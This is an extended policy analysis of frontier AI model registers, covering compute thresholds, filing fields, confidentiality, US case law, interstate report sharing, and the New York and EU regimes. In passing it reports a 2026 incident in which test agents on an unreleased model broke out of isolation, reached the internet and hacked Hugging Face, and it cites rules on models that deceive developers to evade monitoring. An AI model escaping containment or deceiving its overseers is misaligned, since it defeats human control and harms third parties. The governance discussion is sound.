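Regulators therefore get contradictory advice. To keep covering models as capable as those it covered in 2026, New York would have to lower its threshold to about 1.7 × 10^25 in 2027 and lower it again the year after. Epoch AI concludes from the rising number of qualifying models that regulators must either cope with many of them or raise the threshold. The choice depends on the register's purpose. Hadfield's threshold follows the limit of what governments know, so it rises as models grow. A registrar who wants to know about every model that could help someone build a biological weapon has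 to lower the threshold, because that ability doesn't become less dangerous when more models have it.

In June, Anthropic asked for governments to have the power to block dangerous releases (Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic wants governments to have the power to block dangerous AI deployments*). It later circulated a draft federal bill that would treat models above 10^25 FLOP as frontier models. David Sacks, a former AI adviser to President Trump, objected that the draft would eventually cover most of Silicon Valley, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026). *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that he put the leading models at roughly 10^27 FLOP, a hundred times the proposed threshold, and warned of costs for smaller developers.

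Sacks made that comparison on 30 November, four days before Kaplan's article. Most of the Claude models released in 2026 are less than ten times above 10^25, if they are above it at all, so the proposed threshold is closer to the working frontier than Sacks suggested, though his comparison may well hold for the very largest models. His worry about start-ups is more convincing, and a revenue test would address much of it. A low threshold also does not make a bill strict. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, judged the draft much weaker overall than the FRONTIER Act, a rival bill from Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan.

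Whoever updates the compute threshold has to do it quickly. The European Commission can amend the EU's threshold by a delegated act, a form of secondary legislation, without reopening the AI Act. New York and California wrote their threshold of 10^26 operations into statute. New York's office can recommend changes in the annual reports it must produce from January 2028, and California's Department of Technology also makes yearly recommendations, but legislators then have to act on them. If that takes 18 months, the compute needed for a given capability will have fallen about fifteenfold by then, at the rate Ho and colleagues estimate.

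### Tests that do not rely on a fixed number

A relative threshold rises as the largest training run grows. Kumar and Manning considered one that covers every model within a factor of ten of the largest training run to date, and forecast that it would capture a steady 14 to 16 models a year. That would suit a small office. But if the largest run is 10^27 operations and a developer then trains a model with 5 × 10^27, the threshold rises from 10^26 to 5 × 10^26. A Kestrel that took 1.2 × 10^26 would drop off the list that day, although nothing about it had changed. Developers would also have to know the size of their rivals' largest run to tell whether they must register. The registrar could publish that figure each year from its own filings, but it would be accurate only if the company with the largest run had filed honestly.

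Capability tests come closest to measuring what most people want to know. They also capture gains that measures of training can miss, because reinforcement learning can improve a model a great deal while its pretraining stays the same. Radar Digital gives some of Kaplan's figures. Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had almost identical pretraining loss, yet scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's internal capability index. OpenAI's GPT-4.5 had the better pretraining result but scored 137, against 149 for o3, a model trained to reason at length. The test set-ups differed, so small gaps mean little, but that alone is unlikely to explain the gap between the two OpenAI models.

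Kaplan was responding to a proposal by Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, that laboratories agree on limits based partly on pretraining loss. A legislature could also use pretraining loss to decide which models must register, but developers would then have the same reason Kaplan describes to limit pretraining and do more reinforcement learning. Anthropic would rather measure the finished model's capabilities, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI contributes to building the next system, with independent evaluators observing.

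Capability tests are an awkward way to decide who must register, though. Alder would have to run them before it knew whether it had any duty to the registrar, and a less thorough test would be more likely to show that it had none. McKernon and colleagues thought the tests available in 2024 were inadequate for this purpose and proposed adding capability tests later. *Training Compute Thresholds* recommends using compute as a first filter, then evaluations to decide which models need further measures. EU chemical regulation works similarly. Anyone who makes or imports more than a tonne of a substance a year must register it, whether or not it is toxic, and the most worrying substances then need special authorisation.

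A company-level trigger would cover Birch. The law could base it on a developer's total training compute over a year, or on its spending on AI research. Birch's ten runs would then count together. This test is harder to avoid by splitting work into smaller runs, and it stays the same when engineers find a better training method. It could also bring in a firm that spends heavily on many harmless models, such as weather forecasters. That mistake does little harm if registration is only a short filing of names, owners and contacts. Missing a frontier developer does more harm, so a basic register can reasonably use a low compute line together with a revenue or spending floor. If registration carried heavier duties, or the registrar could suspend models, the case for including doubtful companies would be much weaker.

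### New versions of registered models

A register that lists each model separately can quickly fill with new versions. OpenAI's GPT-3 started as eight models, and by 2024 at least fifty could be called GPT-3. McKernon and colleagues propose registering models in families, an idea they take from the FDA, which lets a drug maker register different strengths of the same medicine together. A developer would make one detailed entry for the family and then report only the name of each later version, unless that version exceeded every earlier model in the family by about 20% in size, compute, training data or a dangerous capability.

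If Kestrel's entry records 1.2 × 10^26 FLOP, a smaller, faster version and a medical version with 5% more training each need only a line in the register. A successor at 1.5 × 10^26 FLOP, 25% higher, needs a complete filing. To stop developers from putting everything into one family, McKernon and colleagues would hold all its members to the requirements that apply to the most capable one. They would also require a new family for any model deployed more than two years after the original registration, because better methods could by then have changed what a model trained with the same compute can do.

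The 20% rule has a loophole unless the registrar measures from the last complete filing. Otherwise, four successive versions, each using 19% more compute than the one before, would double the compute without triggering a new filing. The rule can also miss gains like those from Claude 3.5 to 3.7 Sonnet if they come from a modest amount of reinforcement learning. The capability part of the test is meant to catch these gains, but McKernon and colleagues acknowledge that it depends on reliable evaluations, which did not yet exist.

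New York requires a developer to issue a new transparency report for a "substantially modified" model but sets no percentage threshold for what counts as substantial. Each large developer explains in its own safety framework how it decides, so two companies could make the same change to similar models and reach different conclusions.

### Models that stay inside the company

McKernon and colleagues tie registration to public deployment, but they accept that a model could do harm earlier, for instance if its developer lost control of it during testing or a thief copied its parameters. They also point to stricter rules in other industries, where drug companies must register before clinical trials and pesticide makers before manufacturing. But registering models earlier would make the entries less accurate, and many experimental models never reach the public.

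New York's registration duty starts earlier, because it applies to large developers that develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in the state. If Alder keeps a model above 10^26 operations for its own engineers, Alder itself must still register. It must also send the state a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use, every three months unless they agree on another schedule. Alder doesn't have to publish a transparency report, because that duty applies only when a developer deploys a model. Under the statute, deploying a model means making it available to a third party for something other than developing or evaluating it.

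Quarterly summaries suit current development practice better than a rule that applies only at release. If AI systems help build their successors, as Anthropic's proposal assumes, a model can affect what a company builds next long before customers see it. But a summary covers only assessments the company has made, and only for models above the compute threshold.

### Modified open-weight models

Whether someone who further trains an open-weight model must register depends on whose compute counts. Suppose a hospital group uses 10^22 FLOP to fine-tune an open-weight Kestrel that took 1.2 × 10^26 FLOP to train. The adapted model's total is above New York's threshold, but the statute defines a frontier developer as a person who has used, or intends to use, that much compute on the model. The hospital group has used less than a ten-thousandth of the total, so on the most natural reading it is not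 a frontier developer and has nothing to register.

That reading spares thousands of small users a pointless filing, but it leaves a gap when the original model is just below the threshold. Suppose Alder releases a Kestrel model trained with 9 × 10^25 FLOP, and a large software company adds 2 × 10^25 FLOP of reinforcement learning. The resulting model has taken 1.1 × 10^26 FLOP, which is above the threshold. Neither company has to register unless it has another frontier model, because Alder never trained a model above the threshold and the software company didn't use enough compute of its own.

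Under the European Commission's 2025 guidelines, a company that modifies a general-purpose model generally becomes a provider if it uses more than a third of the compute used to train the original. For this Kestrel, a third would be 3 × 10^25 floating-point operations, so the software company would fall outside the rules in Europe too. Alder would still be covered because the original model used nine times the EU's compute threshold.

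## What developers file and who may see it

A register of models needs technical facts as well as the names and contacts that New York collects from companies. McKernon and colleagues drew up a detailed list of fields on the principles that developers should report what they already know and that the registrar should collect only what clearly serves one of the register's purposes.

### Identity and openness

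The developer first files its legal and trade names, tax or business number, legal form, address and emergency contact. If a registrar hears on a Sunday that criminals are using Kestrel to break into hospitals, it should be able to reach somebody at Alder by phone. The developer also lists each version of the model, with its release date and whether it is still on the market. A registrar could also ask for less essential facts, such as foreign ownership, insurance and major customers. Foreign ownership might be useful to export-control officials, but a leaked customer list would mostly help Alder's competitors.

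To report how open a model is, developers answer a few short questions about whether users can obtain its weights (its trained parameters), training data or source code, and what the licence lets them do. Meta's Llama 3 counts as open-weights because Meta released the weights but not the training code or data. The answers affect what the registrar can do in an emergency. If researchers find that Kestrel gives useful help with a nerve agent, Alder can cut off access that afternoon if the model is closed. If Alder has published the weights, nobody can recall them, and the registrar would do better to warn the police and chemical suppliers. Developers risk little by answering, since most of this information is already public.

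### Size, compute and training data

McKernon and colleagues want developers to report both the total number of parameters and the average number active when the model runs on a wide range of inputs. They would accept a total within 10% of the true value, which is generous because the developer's engineers know the exact number. Reported training compute, including any later training, should be within 10% of an independent assessment, and the number of training tokens within 5%.

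Besides helping with forecasts, these figures let a registrar check for inconsistencies, since compute should be roughly six times active parameters times tokens. But the tolerances weaken that check. Suppose a model uses all its parameters, and its developer overstates parameters by 10% and tokens by 5% and understates compute by 10%. Every figure is within tolerance, yet the formula gives 1.1 × 1.05 ÷ 0.9 = 1.28 times the reported compute. A gap of up to 28% therefore doesn't prove that any figure is outside its tolerance, even before allowing for the formula's own imprecision.

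The tolerance on compute causes more trouble near a threshold. A developer could report a model that took 1.05 × 10^26 FLOP as 9.45 × 10^25 and fall below New York's threshold. It could also avoid the complete new filing that McKernon and colleagues want when a new version exceeds its family's best by 20%. Suppose the old model took 1.3 × 10^26 FLOP and the new one took 1.6 × 10^26, or 23% more. If the developer reports the old model 10% high and the new one 10% low, the entries are 1.43 × 10^26 and 1.44 × 10^26, which are almost identical. Making developers use one counting method for the whole family would remove most of this problem.

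Token counts are less precise than they look, because developers use different programs to cut text into tokens. Alder's program might divide a novel into 130,000 tokens and Birch's into 110,000, so both companies could count correctly and still report figures 18% apart for the same text.

Developers would also choose the types of data from a list that includes text, images, audio, video, and biological and chemical data. If Alder reported genetic data for a general-purpose model, the registrar could ask why it was there. McKernon and colleagues would not initially ask where the data came from or who owned the copyright, because they expect strong resistance and the answers could expose developers to lawsuits. Leaving out these questions makes the register easier to establish, but the register would not help authors who suspect that a company has trained on their books.

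The size, compute and data figures are also commercially sensitive when taken together. Researchers have found that a model improves most when its size, data and compute grow in the right proportions. A rival that saw Kestrel's figures would learn the proportions Alder chose, which Alder may have spent millions of dollars on experiments to find.

### Architecture and hardware

Developers would describe a model's architecture, or internal design, by giving its general type, the number and kinds of layers, any external memory, and the kinds of input and output. The description should be detailed enough for an expert to tell the model from similar ones that perform differently, but not to copy it. Officials need some of this information to interpret parameter counts, since a small model with a better design can outperform a larger one. However, the description is hard to verify, and developers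 have strong reasons to be vague.

McKernon and colleagues would ask for less information about hardware, because a list of data centres and their locations would help saboteurs and spies while giving officials little immediate benefit. They recommend that each developer report the total computing capacity of the clusters that train and run the model, whether it uses a cloud service and, if so, which one. They recommend less strongly that developers also report the number and type of chips.

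### Security, test results and monitoring

Developers would describe how they protect the weights, private training data, source code and any personal information used in training. A registrar could then notice if the company with the most dangerous model had the weakest security. But a full description would also help a thief. McKernon and colleagues want governments to adopt a common framework, such as the security levels that the research organisation RAND devised for model weights. These range from security that can stop amateurs to security that can stop the most capable states. Reporting a level would let officials compare developers and would reveal far less than a network diagram.

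The evaluation entries are probably the most useful in the register and the most dangerous if leaked. McKernon and colleagues would not require any particular test, but they would have developers report which evaluations they ran, how they ran them and what they found, including successful attempts to get past the safeguards. Where possible, developers would also share results for individual questions, which can matter more than an average. A model that refuses 99% of harmful requests might still answer every question about one particular toxin. Scores from different developers may not be comparable unless the developers tested in the same way.

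After release, developers watch for misuse and faults. They would tell the registrar which safety measures they track, what level triggers a response, what that response is and how they review the system. An official can use this information to judge whether anyone would notice a problem. The trigger levels would also be useful to a fraudster, because someone who knows that Alder reviews an account after five blocked requests can stop at four.

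The last field carries almost no risk. It describes what the model does and its main uses in a few plain sentences, with links to public documentation.

### When the filing is due

Developers would file just before public release, when they have final figures for compute and test results. Each qualifying new model needs its own filing, so the twice-yearly update is mainly for changes to existing entries, such as weaker security or a new way to use an old model.

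In September 2024 the US Bureau of Industry and Security proposed quarterly reports that would also cover developers' plans for the next six months. McKernon and colleagues thought unconditional quarterly reports would put constant pressure on developers and add little information, while entries updated yearly would go out of date. Even six months is too long to wait for some news. If thieves copy Kestrel's weights in January, the registrar shouldn't find out in June. If a register records security measures, developers need a separate duty to report such events promptly.

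### A sample filing

Alder's filing for Kestrel might look like this under the split between public and confidential entries that McKernon and colleagues recommend:

| Field | Alder's entry | Who can see it |
|---|---|---|
| Developer, model and register number | Alder Inc.; Kestrel 1.0; FM-0042 | Anyone |
| Status | Registered | Anyone |
| Organisation | Tax number, address, 24-hour contact | Approved officials |
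| Openness | Closed: no public access to weights, data or code | Approved officials |
| Parameters | 500 billion, all active | Approved officials |
| Training compute | 1.3 × 10^26 FLOP, of which 10^25 came after the first run | Approved officials |
| Training data | 40 trillion tokens; text, images, some genetic data | Approved officials |
| Architecture | Transformer with 120 attention and 120 feed-forward layers; accepts text and images | Approved officials |
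| Hardware | Capacity of 5 × 10^19 FLOP per second, from one named cloud provider | Approved officials |
| Security | RAND level 3 for weights; measures for data and code described | Approved officials |
| Evaluations | Refused 970 of 1,000 requests for help with biological weapons; testers bypassed safeguards in 2 of 40 sessions | Approved officials |
| Functions | Writes text and code; answers questions about images | Approved officials |
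| Monitoring | Automatic screening; staff review accounts after repeated alerts | Approved officials |

Officials can check one entry against another. If training used about 40% of the cluster's capacity, 1.3 × 10^26 operations would take roughly 75 days. If Alder's engineers say it took three weeks, at least one of the figures is wrong, because even at full capacity the cluster could do only about 9 × 10^25 operations in that time. McKernon and colleagues do not list training time among their fields, so the registrar would have to ask for it.

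Alder may have published some of the confidential entries on its own website, but nobody outside government could compare those statements with the filing.

### Reasons for secrecy

Trade secrets and hazardous test results account for most of the secrecy. McKernon and colleagues also worry that publishing each company's progress could encourage rivals to hurry and neglect safety. They add the practical reasons that a private register would face less public scrutiny, fewer legal complications and less resistance from the companies. These make a confidential register easier to set up, but the public gains little from reduced scrutiny.

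Putting every developer's secrets in one place also makes the register a more attractive target for attack. Governments have a mixed record of protecting sensitive information and sites. In 2015, hackers based in China breached the US Office of Personnel Management, affecting 22.1 million records. In another case, a nun and two pacifists got past the guards at a site holding 100 tons of enriched uranium and stayed for several hours.

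The safest option is to collect less information, as McKernon and colleagues do by leaving out data-centre locations. A registrar could also store test results separately from names and contact details, so someone who broke into one system would not get both. Staff who update addresses don't need to read about weaknesses in Kestrel's biological safeguards.

### The case for publication

A public register would let researchers, journalists and competitors, who far outnumber registry staff, look for errors. McKernon and colleagues acknowledge that public registers bring the most accountability. Americans can use public drug records to check that a medicine has government approval or to find a cheaper equivalent.

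The proposed split also keeps some information secret unnecessarily. Anyone who downloads an open-weight model can count its parameters, so hiding the number in the register protects nothing. Other information becomes less sensitive over time, so a registrar could publish a closed model's size three years after release while keeping its security arrangements confidential indefinitely.

Publishing totals is another option, but totals can reveal individual companies' figures when few companies file. If only Alder and Birch had models above 10^27 FLOP, each could subtract its own compute from the published total and find the other's.

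Hadfield and colleagues, who also favour confidential filing, would let customers and service providers ask developers for proof of registration. McKernon and colleagues would add a searchable public portal, a unique number for each model, and digital certificates like those behind the padlock in a web browser. A bank considering Kestrel could then check the model's registration in a minute.

The bank would have more trouble with a model that isn't listed. Birch might say that its model took only 8 × 10^25 FLOP to train and so didn't need to be registered, but the bank couldn't check, because compute figures are confidential. McKernon and colleagues expect developers to give large customers contractual guarantees that a model is either registered or exempt. A registrar could also confirm exemptions, but it would need filings from companies below the threshold.

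McKernon and colleagues propose a public symbol for registered models. Customers could easily mistake it for a safety mark, although the register would set no safety standard. American medical device rules treat it as misbranding when a company implies that registration means official approval, and an AI register with a public symbol would need a similar rule.

### Trade secrets and the *Monsanto* case

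A promise of confidentiality has legal consequences in the United States. In the leading case, *Ruckelshaus v Monsanto* (1984), Monsanto had given the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) health, safety and environmental data to register its pesticides. It objected to rules that let the agency use the data when considering other companies' applications and disclose some of it. The Supreme Court accepted that trade secrets can be property under the Fifth Amendment, which bars the government from taking private property for public use without compensation.

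The ruling depended on the law in force when Monsanto submitted its data. The U.S. Supreme Court found no taking for data submitted before 22 October 1972, because the statute did not yet address disclosure and Monsanto had no express promise of secrecy. A general law that punished officials for unauthorised leaks did not count as such a promise. The Court also found no taking for data submitted after 30 September 1978, because the statute by then made clear what the agency could do with it. Data submitted between those dates came with a statutory promise to protect trade secrets, so using or disclosing it could be a taking.

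McKernon and colleagues recommend that the register be confidential "initially". If a legislature promised unconditional secrecy and then opened the register five years later, the early filings would resemble Monsanto's from the middle period, and the government might have to pay for disclosing them. A wiser law would state from the start which entries may become public and when.

But *Monsanto* may not protect every register. The Court treated permission to sell pesticides as a benefit that companies received in exchange for data. In *Horne v. Department of Agriculture* (2015), it declined to treat ordinary raisin sales as a comparable benefit, and a developer could argue that offering a language model is more like selling raisins. In *Philip Morris v. Reilly* (2002), a federal appeals court struck down a Massachusetts law that required tobacco companies to report each brand's ingredients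 and allowed the state to publish them. Both cases give developers a stronger argument against publication than against a filing that stays secret.

### The First Amendment

Developers can also object that a filing is compelled speech, since the First Amendment limits the government's power to make people speak. Under *Zauderer v. Office of Disciplinary Counsel* (1985), courts are fairly lenient when a law makes a business disclose purely factual and uncontroversial information about what it sells. A parameter count fits that description well, but an estimate of how likely Kestrel is to contribute to a catastrophe doesn't, because it is partly opinion.

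In *X Corp. v. Bonta* (2024), a federal appeals court held that California probably could not make social media companies report how they define and handle categories such as hate speech. A registrar is therefore legally safer asking for compute, test methods and scores than asking for the developer's views on AI risk.

Confidential filing weakens the objection, because the developer doesn't have to tell the public anything, but may not overcome it. In *Americans for Prosperity Foundation v. Bonta* (2021), the Supreme Court struck down California's demand that charities give the attorney general the names of their major donors in confidence. The state had rarely used the donor forms to start investigations and had accidentally posted nearly 2,000 of them online. The Court relied on freedom of association, which an AI company could not easily invoke to avoid reporting a token count. Still,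 a registrar that leaks its filings or never uses them would have a harder time defending the duty to file.

In December 2025 xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, brought trade-secret and free-speech claims against a California law that requires developers to publish summaries of their training data. A ruling on that publication requirement would not settle whether a registrar could collect the same facts in confidence.

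### Sharing confidential reports between states

A confidential filing in one state doesn't help officials in another unless the states can share it. In *New York Could Share Frontier AI Safety Reports Nationwide Without New Legislation*, Narayan (2026) proposes that states exchange confidential safety reports through an existing platform for financial regulators. He is particularly concerned with models that companies use internally, sometimes with fewer safeguards than their public products.

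His example is from July 2026, when OpenAI was testing the hacking abilities of a group of AI agents. Most ran on an unreleased research model, and OpenAI had switched off safeguards that normally block high-risk activity. The agents were supposed to be isolated from one another, but they found a way to communicate, gained access to the internet and together hacked into Hugging Face. A register that covers only publicly released models would not have included that research model.

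NMLS, the system that American states use to license mortgage lenders and other financial firms, shows how such sharing can work. According to NMLS's *MSB Call Report Information Sharing*, a federal statute lets state and federal officials who oversee the mortgage or financial services industry share material in the system without losing its confidentiality or legal privilege. A New York law, reproduced by FindLaw, also lets the state's financial regulator make sharing agreements with other government agencies.

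New York's AI office fits this arrangement because it belongs to the Department of Financial Services, as KPMG's *State AI Safety Laws* notes. The fit is less clear in California, where developers send incident reports and summaries of risk assessments to the Governor's Office of Emergency Services, through the portal described in Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center*. That office does not regulate finance, so the NMLS protections might not cover it. California's financial regulator could receive New York's reports, but might not be allowed to pass them to the emergency staff who would have to respond. Lawyers could also dispute whether a report on a model's hacking abilities belongs in a system for licensing lenders.

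Sharing more widely also increases the damage from a breach. Faegre Drinker (2026) reports that critics of a federal scheme for sharing software vulnerabilities fear that a single platform would become a target. The same concern applies to a single store of several states' AI safety reports. States could reduce the risk by sending each other short notices and keeping the full reports themselves until someone needs them.

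Some information may be too sensitive to share at all. Thurnherr (2025), in *Which Information should the UK and US AISI share with an International Network …*, argues that the British and American AI safety institutes should share some categories of information with partner institutes abroad, withhold others and decide the rest case by case. Under a similar approach, New York might routinely send other states Alder's emergency contact and a warning that Alder's safeguards had failed, but withhold the prompts that defeated them.

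Congress could also leave states with much less material to share. The FRONTIER Act would displace state rules on transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. *Congress Moves at Tech Pace* notes that the bill's sponsor lists the California, New York and Illinois laws among those it would override.

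## How registers work in New York, the European Union and China

New York's register of large frontier developers becomes compulsory on 1 January 2027 unless Congress overrides it. The European Union already requires developers to notify it of individual models. China has required companies to file details of certain algorithms since 2022, and of chatbots and similar services open to the public since 2023. New York therefore lists companies, the EU lists models and China mostly lists products, so officials in each place learn different things.

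### New York's disclosure statement

New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December and signed a heavily amended version on 27 March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. The amended law makes an office in the state's Department of Financial Services responsible for the register. The office is now called the Office of Digital Innovation, Governance, Integrity and Trust (DIGIT).

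In September, Spangler (2026) expected New York to start requiring registration in November and enforcing the law in January (*NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces*). According to EconoTimes, DIGIT opened its online portal on 10 November, which left developers a little over seven weeks to file.

Large developers based elsewhere must also register if they develop, deploy or operate a frontier model even partly in New York. If Alder trains its model Kestrel in Texas and sells access to customers in Brooklyn, it probably has to register.

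*N.Y. General Business Law Section 1428* sets out what goes in the filing, which is called a disclosure statement. Alder gives its main address, three contacts, every name under which it does business and the address of each office it keeps in New York.

The part about owners takes the most work. If the developer or its ultimate parent is privately held, the statement lists everyone who beneficially owns at least 5% of the developer or did so in the previous five years. A beneficial owner is whoever enjoys the benefits of ownership, even if the shares are in another name. If the developer or its parent is publicly traded, the statement lists only those who own at least 50%.

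Suppose Alder is a private company. Its founder owns 12%, a foreign sovereign wealth fund 7% and a chip maker 5%. Hundreds of employees have tiny stakes, and a venture fund sold its 8% stake two years ago. Alder lists the founder, the two investors and the venture fund. If Alder then goes public and nobody owns half of it, its next statement lists no owners, although the sovereign wealth fund may still have its 7%. Securities law makes large holders of public companies disclose their stakes elsewhere, but an official will have to look for them outside the register.

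Alder must renew its statement every two years, or sooner if the frontier model changes owner. This is slightly odd, because the statement doesn't have to name Alder's models. If Alder sold Kestrel to its rival Birch, it would have to renew the statement even if the statement never mentioned Kestrel.

The statute doesn't specify whether the list of developers that DIGIT must publish will include their owners. It exempts incident reports and summaries of risk assessments from New York's public records law, but not disclosure statements. A journalist could therefore request Alder's list of owners, and DIGIT would need another legal ground to refuse.

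DIGIT may be able to add facts about models to the register without new legislation. Section 1428 requires the statement to contain "all the information required by the office", and the next section authorises DIGIT to write rules and to consider further reporting requirements that would help safety and transparency. A developer could argue that a demand for parameter counts goes beyond a section about names and owners, but the wording gives DIGIT a reasonable case.

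### The other reports that reach DIGIT

The disclosure statement is the least informative document DIGIT will receive. Developers must also report critical safety incidents to DIGIT, and large developers must send it summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use.

The New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, the bill that contains the amended law, requires an incident report to give the date, explain why the event qualifies, describe it in a short plain statement and say whether it involved internal use of a model. The developer has 72 hours to report, counted from when it knows enough to reasonably believe that an incident has happened. If there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer has 24 hours to tell a suitable authority, such as the police.

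The definition of a critical safety incident is narrower than the phrase suggests. It covers four kinds of event:

- someone gains unauthorised access to a model's weights, alters them or steals them, and death or bodily injury results
- a catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm
- the developer loses control of a model and death or bodily injury results
- a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk

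If a thief copied Kestrel's weights but did not use them, the theft would not count as a critical safety incident. Alder would not have to report it until somebody got hurt, and by then the copies could have spread widely. The threshold for catastrophic risk is also high. The term means a foreseeable and material risk of contributing to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in one incident.

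The law was not yet in force in July 2026, when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during a test. If it had been, OpenAI's duty to report would have been debatable. Nobody was hurt and the damage was far below $1 billion, so only the item on deception could apply. OpenAI's lawyers could have argued that the agents were in an evaluation. The state could have answered that the evaluation was designed to test hacking, not to make the agents deceive OpenAI. A registrar that hopes to hear about near misses would want a clearer rule.

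WRFA's *AI Developers Required To Register With NYS, Follow Strict Guidelines* (2026) notes that members of the public can also report suspected incidents. DIGIT must review developers' reports but can choose whether to review the public's. An engineer at Birch could report a model that the company never mentioned to DIGIT this way, though the form is meant for incidents and is awkward to use for a missing registration.

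DIGIT must restrict the summaries of internal risk to authorised staff. It can pass both the summaries and incident reports to other government bodies, and must consider sending them to the attorney general. Its annual reports to the governor and legislative leaders will include anonymised totals of the incidents it has reviewed.

Developers publish two important documents, their safety frameworks and transparency reports, on their own websites and don't have to send them to DIGIT. A transparency report gives a model's release date, languages, types of output, intended uses and restrictions on use. DIGIT or anyone else could collect these reports to build an unofficial register of released models. The register would lack training compute, because the law doesn't require developers to include it in the reports.

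Hochul has launched a research centre at the State University of New York's Binghamton campus that will evaluate advanced AI systems and help DIGIT review companies' frameworks, according to Chip Dispatch's *New York Opens AI Safety Registration Portal* (2026). This work will produce much more knowledge about AI than checking addresses does.

The law also lets DIGIT designate a federal reporting requirement that is at least roughly as strict as New York's, and a developer can then comply with that one instead. The developer still has to send DIGIT a copy of each report when it sends the original to the federal government, so New York would continue to get the information, though it would no longer control the form of the reports.

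### Notifying the European Commission of a model

In the EU, a provider (a company that develops a general-purpose model and puts it on the European market) must notify the European Commission when the model meets the test for systemic risk. The provider has two weeks from the day the model meets the test, or from the day it becomes known that it will, according to *Article 52*, the Commission's official page on that part of the AI Act. The page uses the Act's text as of 27 July 2026, after lawmakers had passed the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments that delayed other parts of the Act but left the two-week duty in place.

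The second starting point matters most in practice, since developers plan large training runs in advance. In its 2025 guidelines, the Commission expects them to estimate a model's compute before the main run begins. Suppose Alder plans to train Kestrel with 1.2 × 10^26 operations on a cluster that can perform 5 × 10^19 a second, and expects to use 40% of that capacity. The whole run will take about 69 days. Kestrel will pass the EU's threshold of 10^25 operations on the sixth day, but Alder will know this before the run starts, so its two weeks may run out while Kestrel is still being trained.

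This is much earlier than the filing just before release that McKernon and colleagues proposed. Early notice gives officials time to prepare but little information. Alder can report its planned compute but has no final test results, and Kestrel may turn out worse than expected or never reach the market.

The notification must include the information needed to show that the model meets the test. For a model that qualifies by compute, this is mostly the compute estimate and how the provider arrived at it. If the provider argues against the classification and the Commission rejects the arguments as too weak, the model stays classified.

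If the Commission learns of a qualifying model that nobody has notified, it can designate the model itself. It can also designate a model below the compute line, either on its own initiative or after an alert from a panel of independent scientists, based on criteria such as the model's capabilities and number of users. This would let the EU reach Birch's efficient models, which fall outside New York's law. A provider can ask for a reassessment six months after a designation, and again six months after the Commission decides to maintain it.

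Alder must notify the Commission, but it does not need the Commission's consent to continue training Kestrel or to release it. The European Commission's *General-purpose AI obligations under the AI Act* lists the other duties that come with the classification, which include assessing and reducing risks and reporting incidents. All these duties began on 2 August 2025, but the original Act gave providers two more years to bring models already on the market into compliance, so the Commission's early information about models was bound to be incomplete.

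### The Commission's list and the files behind it

The Commission must publish a list of models with systemic risk and keep it up to date, while protecting trade secrets and intellectual property. The Act sets no date for the first edition and doesn't specify what the list should contain beyond the models themselves, so a list of names would be enough. A European hospital could still use such a list to check whether the EU treats the model it wants to use as especially risky, which New York's list cannot show.

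Most of the technical detail stays in files that providers keep and hand over on request. The Act requires every provider of a general-purpose model to draw up technical documentation, with a lighter duty for some open-source models. The required contents include:

- the model's architecture and number of parameters
- the kinds of input and output it handles
- its training methods and the nature and origin of its data
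- the compute and time used in training
- its known or estimated energy use

Providers of models with systemic risk add their evaluation results and a description of any adversarial testing, in which testers try to make the model misbehave.

These contents overlap heavily with the fields that McKernon and colleagues wanted in a register, and also include training time and the origin of the training data. Providers must also publish a summary of their training content, so some of this information is public.

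In the EU, developers keep the files on their models until the Commission asks for them. A central database would let an analyst compare every model right away, but the Commission's analysts have to know what to ask for, write to each company and wait. The advantage is that a hacker who breaks into the Commission's computers won't find the architecture of every frontier model there. Companies that follow the EU's voluntary code of practice partly make up for the lack of a central database by sending the Commission a safety report on each model with systemic risk before they release it.

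The AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models, could not use its enforcement powers during the first year. It could use them from 2 August 2026 and sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* ("GPAI" stands for general-purpose AI). The heading was "Simple request for information", but Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents companies in dealings with European regulators, found the requests less simple than the heading suggests.

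After the Hugging Face break-in, Brando Benifei, who steered the AI Act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU had learned of the incident from a company's blog post, according to *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*, a report from the Chinese business news service Yicai (高, 2026). He wanted the AI Office to use its powers more actively. A notification could not have fixed this problem, because knowing that a model exists and how much compute went into it doesn't tell an official what the model has done since. For that, the EU relies on incident reports, requests for information and people who come forward. The Commission has opened separate channels for complaints from the public, complaints from companies that build on others' models, and tips from whistleblowers (高, 2026).

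### Europe's database of high-risk systems

Articles 49 and 71 of the AI Act create an EU database of high-risk AI systems, which are products meant for sensitive uses such as sorting job applicants, grading students or deciding who gets welfare benefits. When people say that the AI Act has a register, they often mean this database rather than a register of frontier models.

Suppose a small Berlin company uses Alder's model, Kestrel, to build a tool that ranks job applications. Alder notifies the Commission about Kestrel, and the company registers its tool in the database before selling it, even if the tool is only a thin layer of software on top of Kestrel. The company could still have to register if it replaced Kestrel with a simple decision tree.

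The entry gives the provider's name and contact details, the product's trade name and intended purpose, a short account of the data it uses and how it operates, the countries where it is available, and whether it is on sale, withdrawn or recalled. The provider also uploads its instructions for use and its declaration that the product meets the Act's requirements. Public authorities that use a high-risk system register that use, so a person refused a benefit in Lyon should be able to look up whether the agency had an AI system for such decisions.

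Most entries in the EU register will be public and machine-readable, which makes it the most open of the official registers considered here, but there are large exceptions. Systems for policing, migration and border control go into a restricted section that only the Commission and certain national authorities can access. Police forces have understandable reasons not to publicize how their software works, but mistakes in these systems can get someone imprisoned or deported. Systems for critical infrastructure, such as electricity supply, go into national registers instead.

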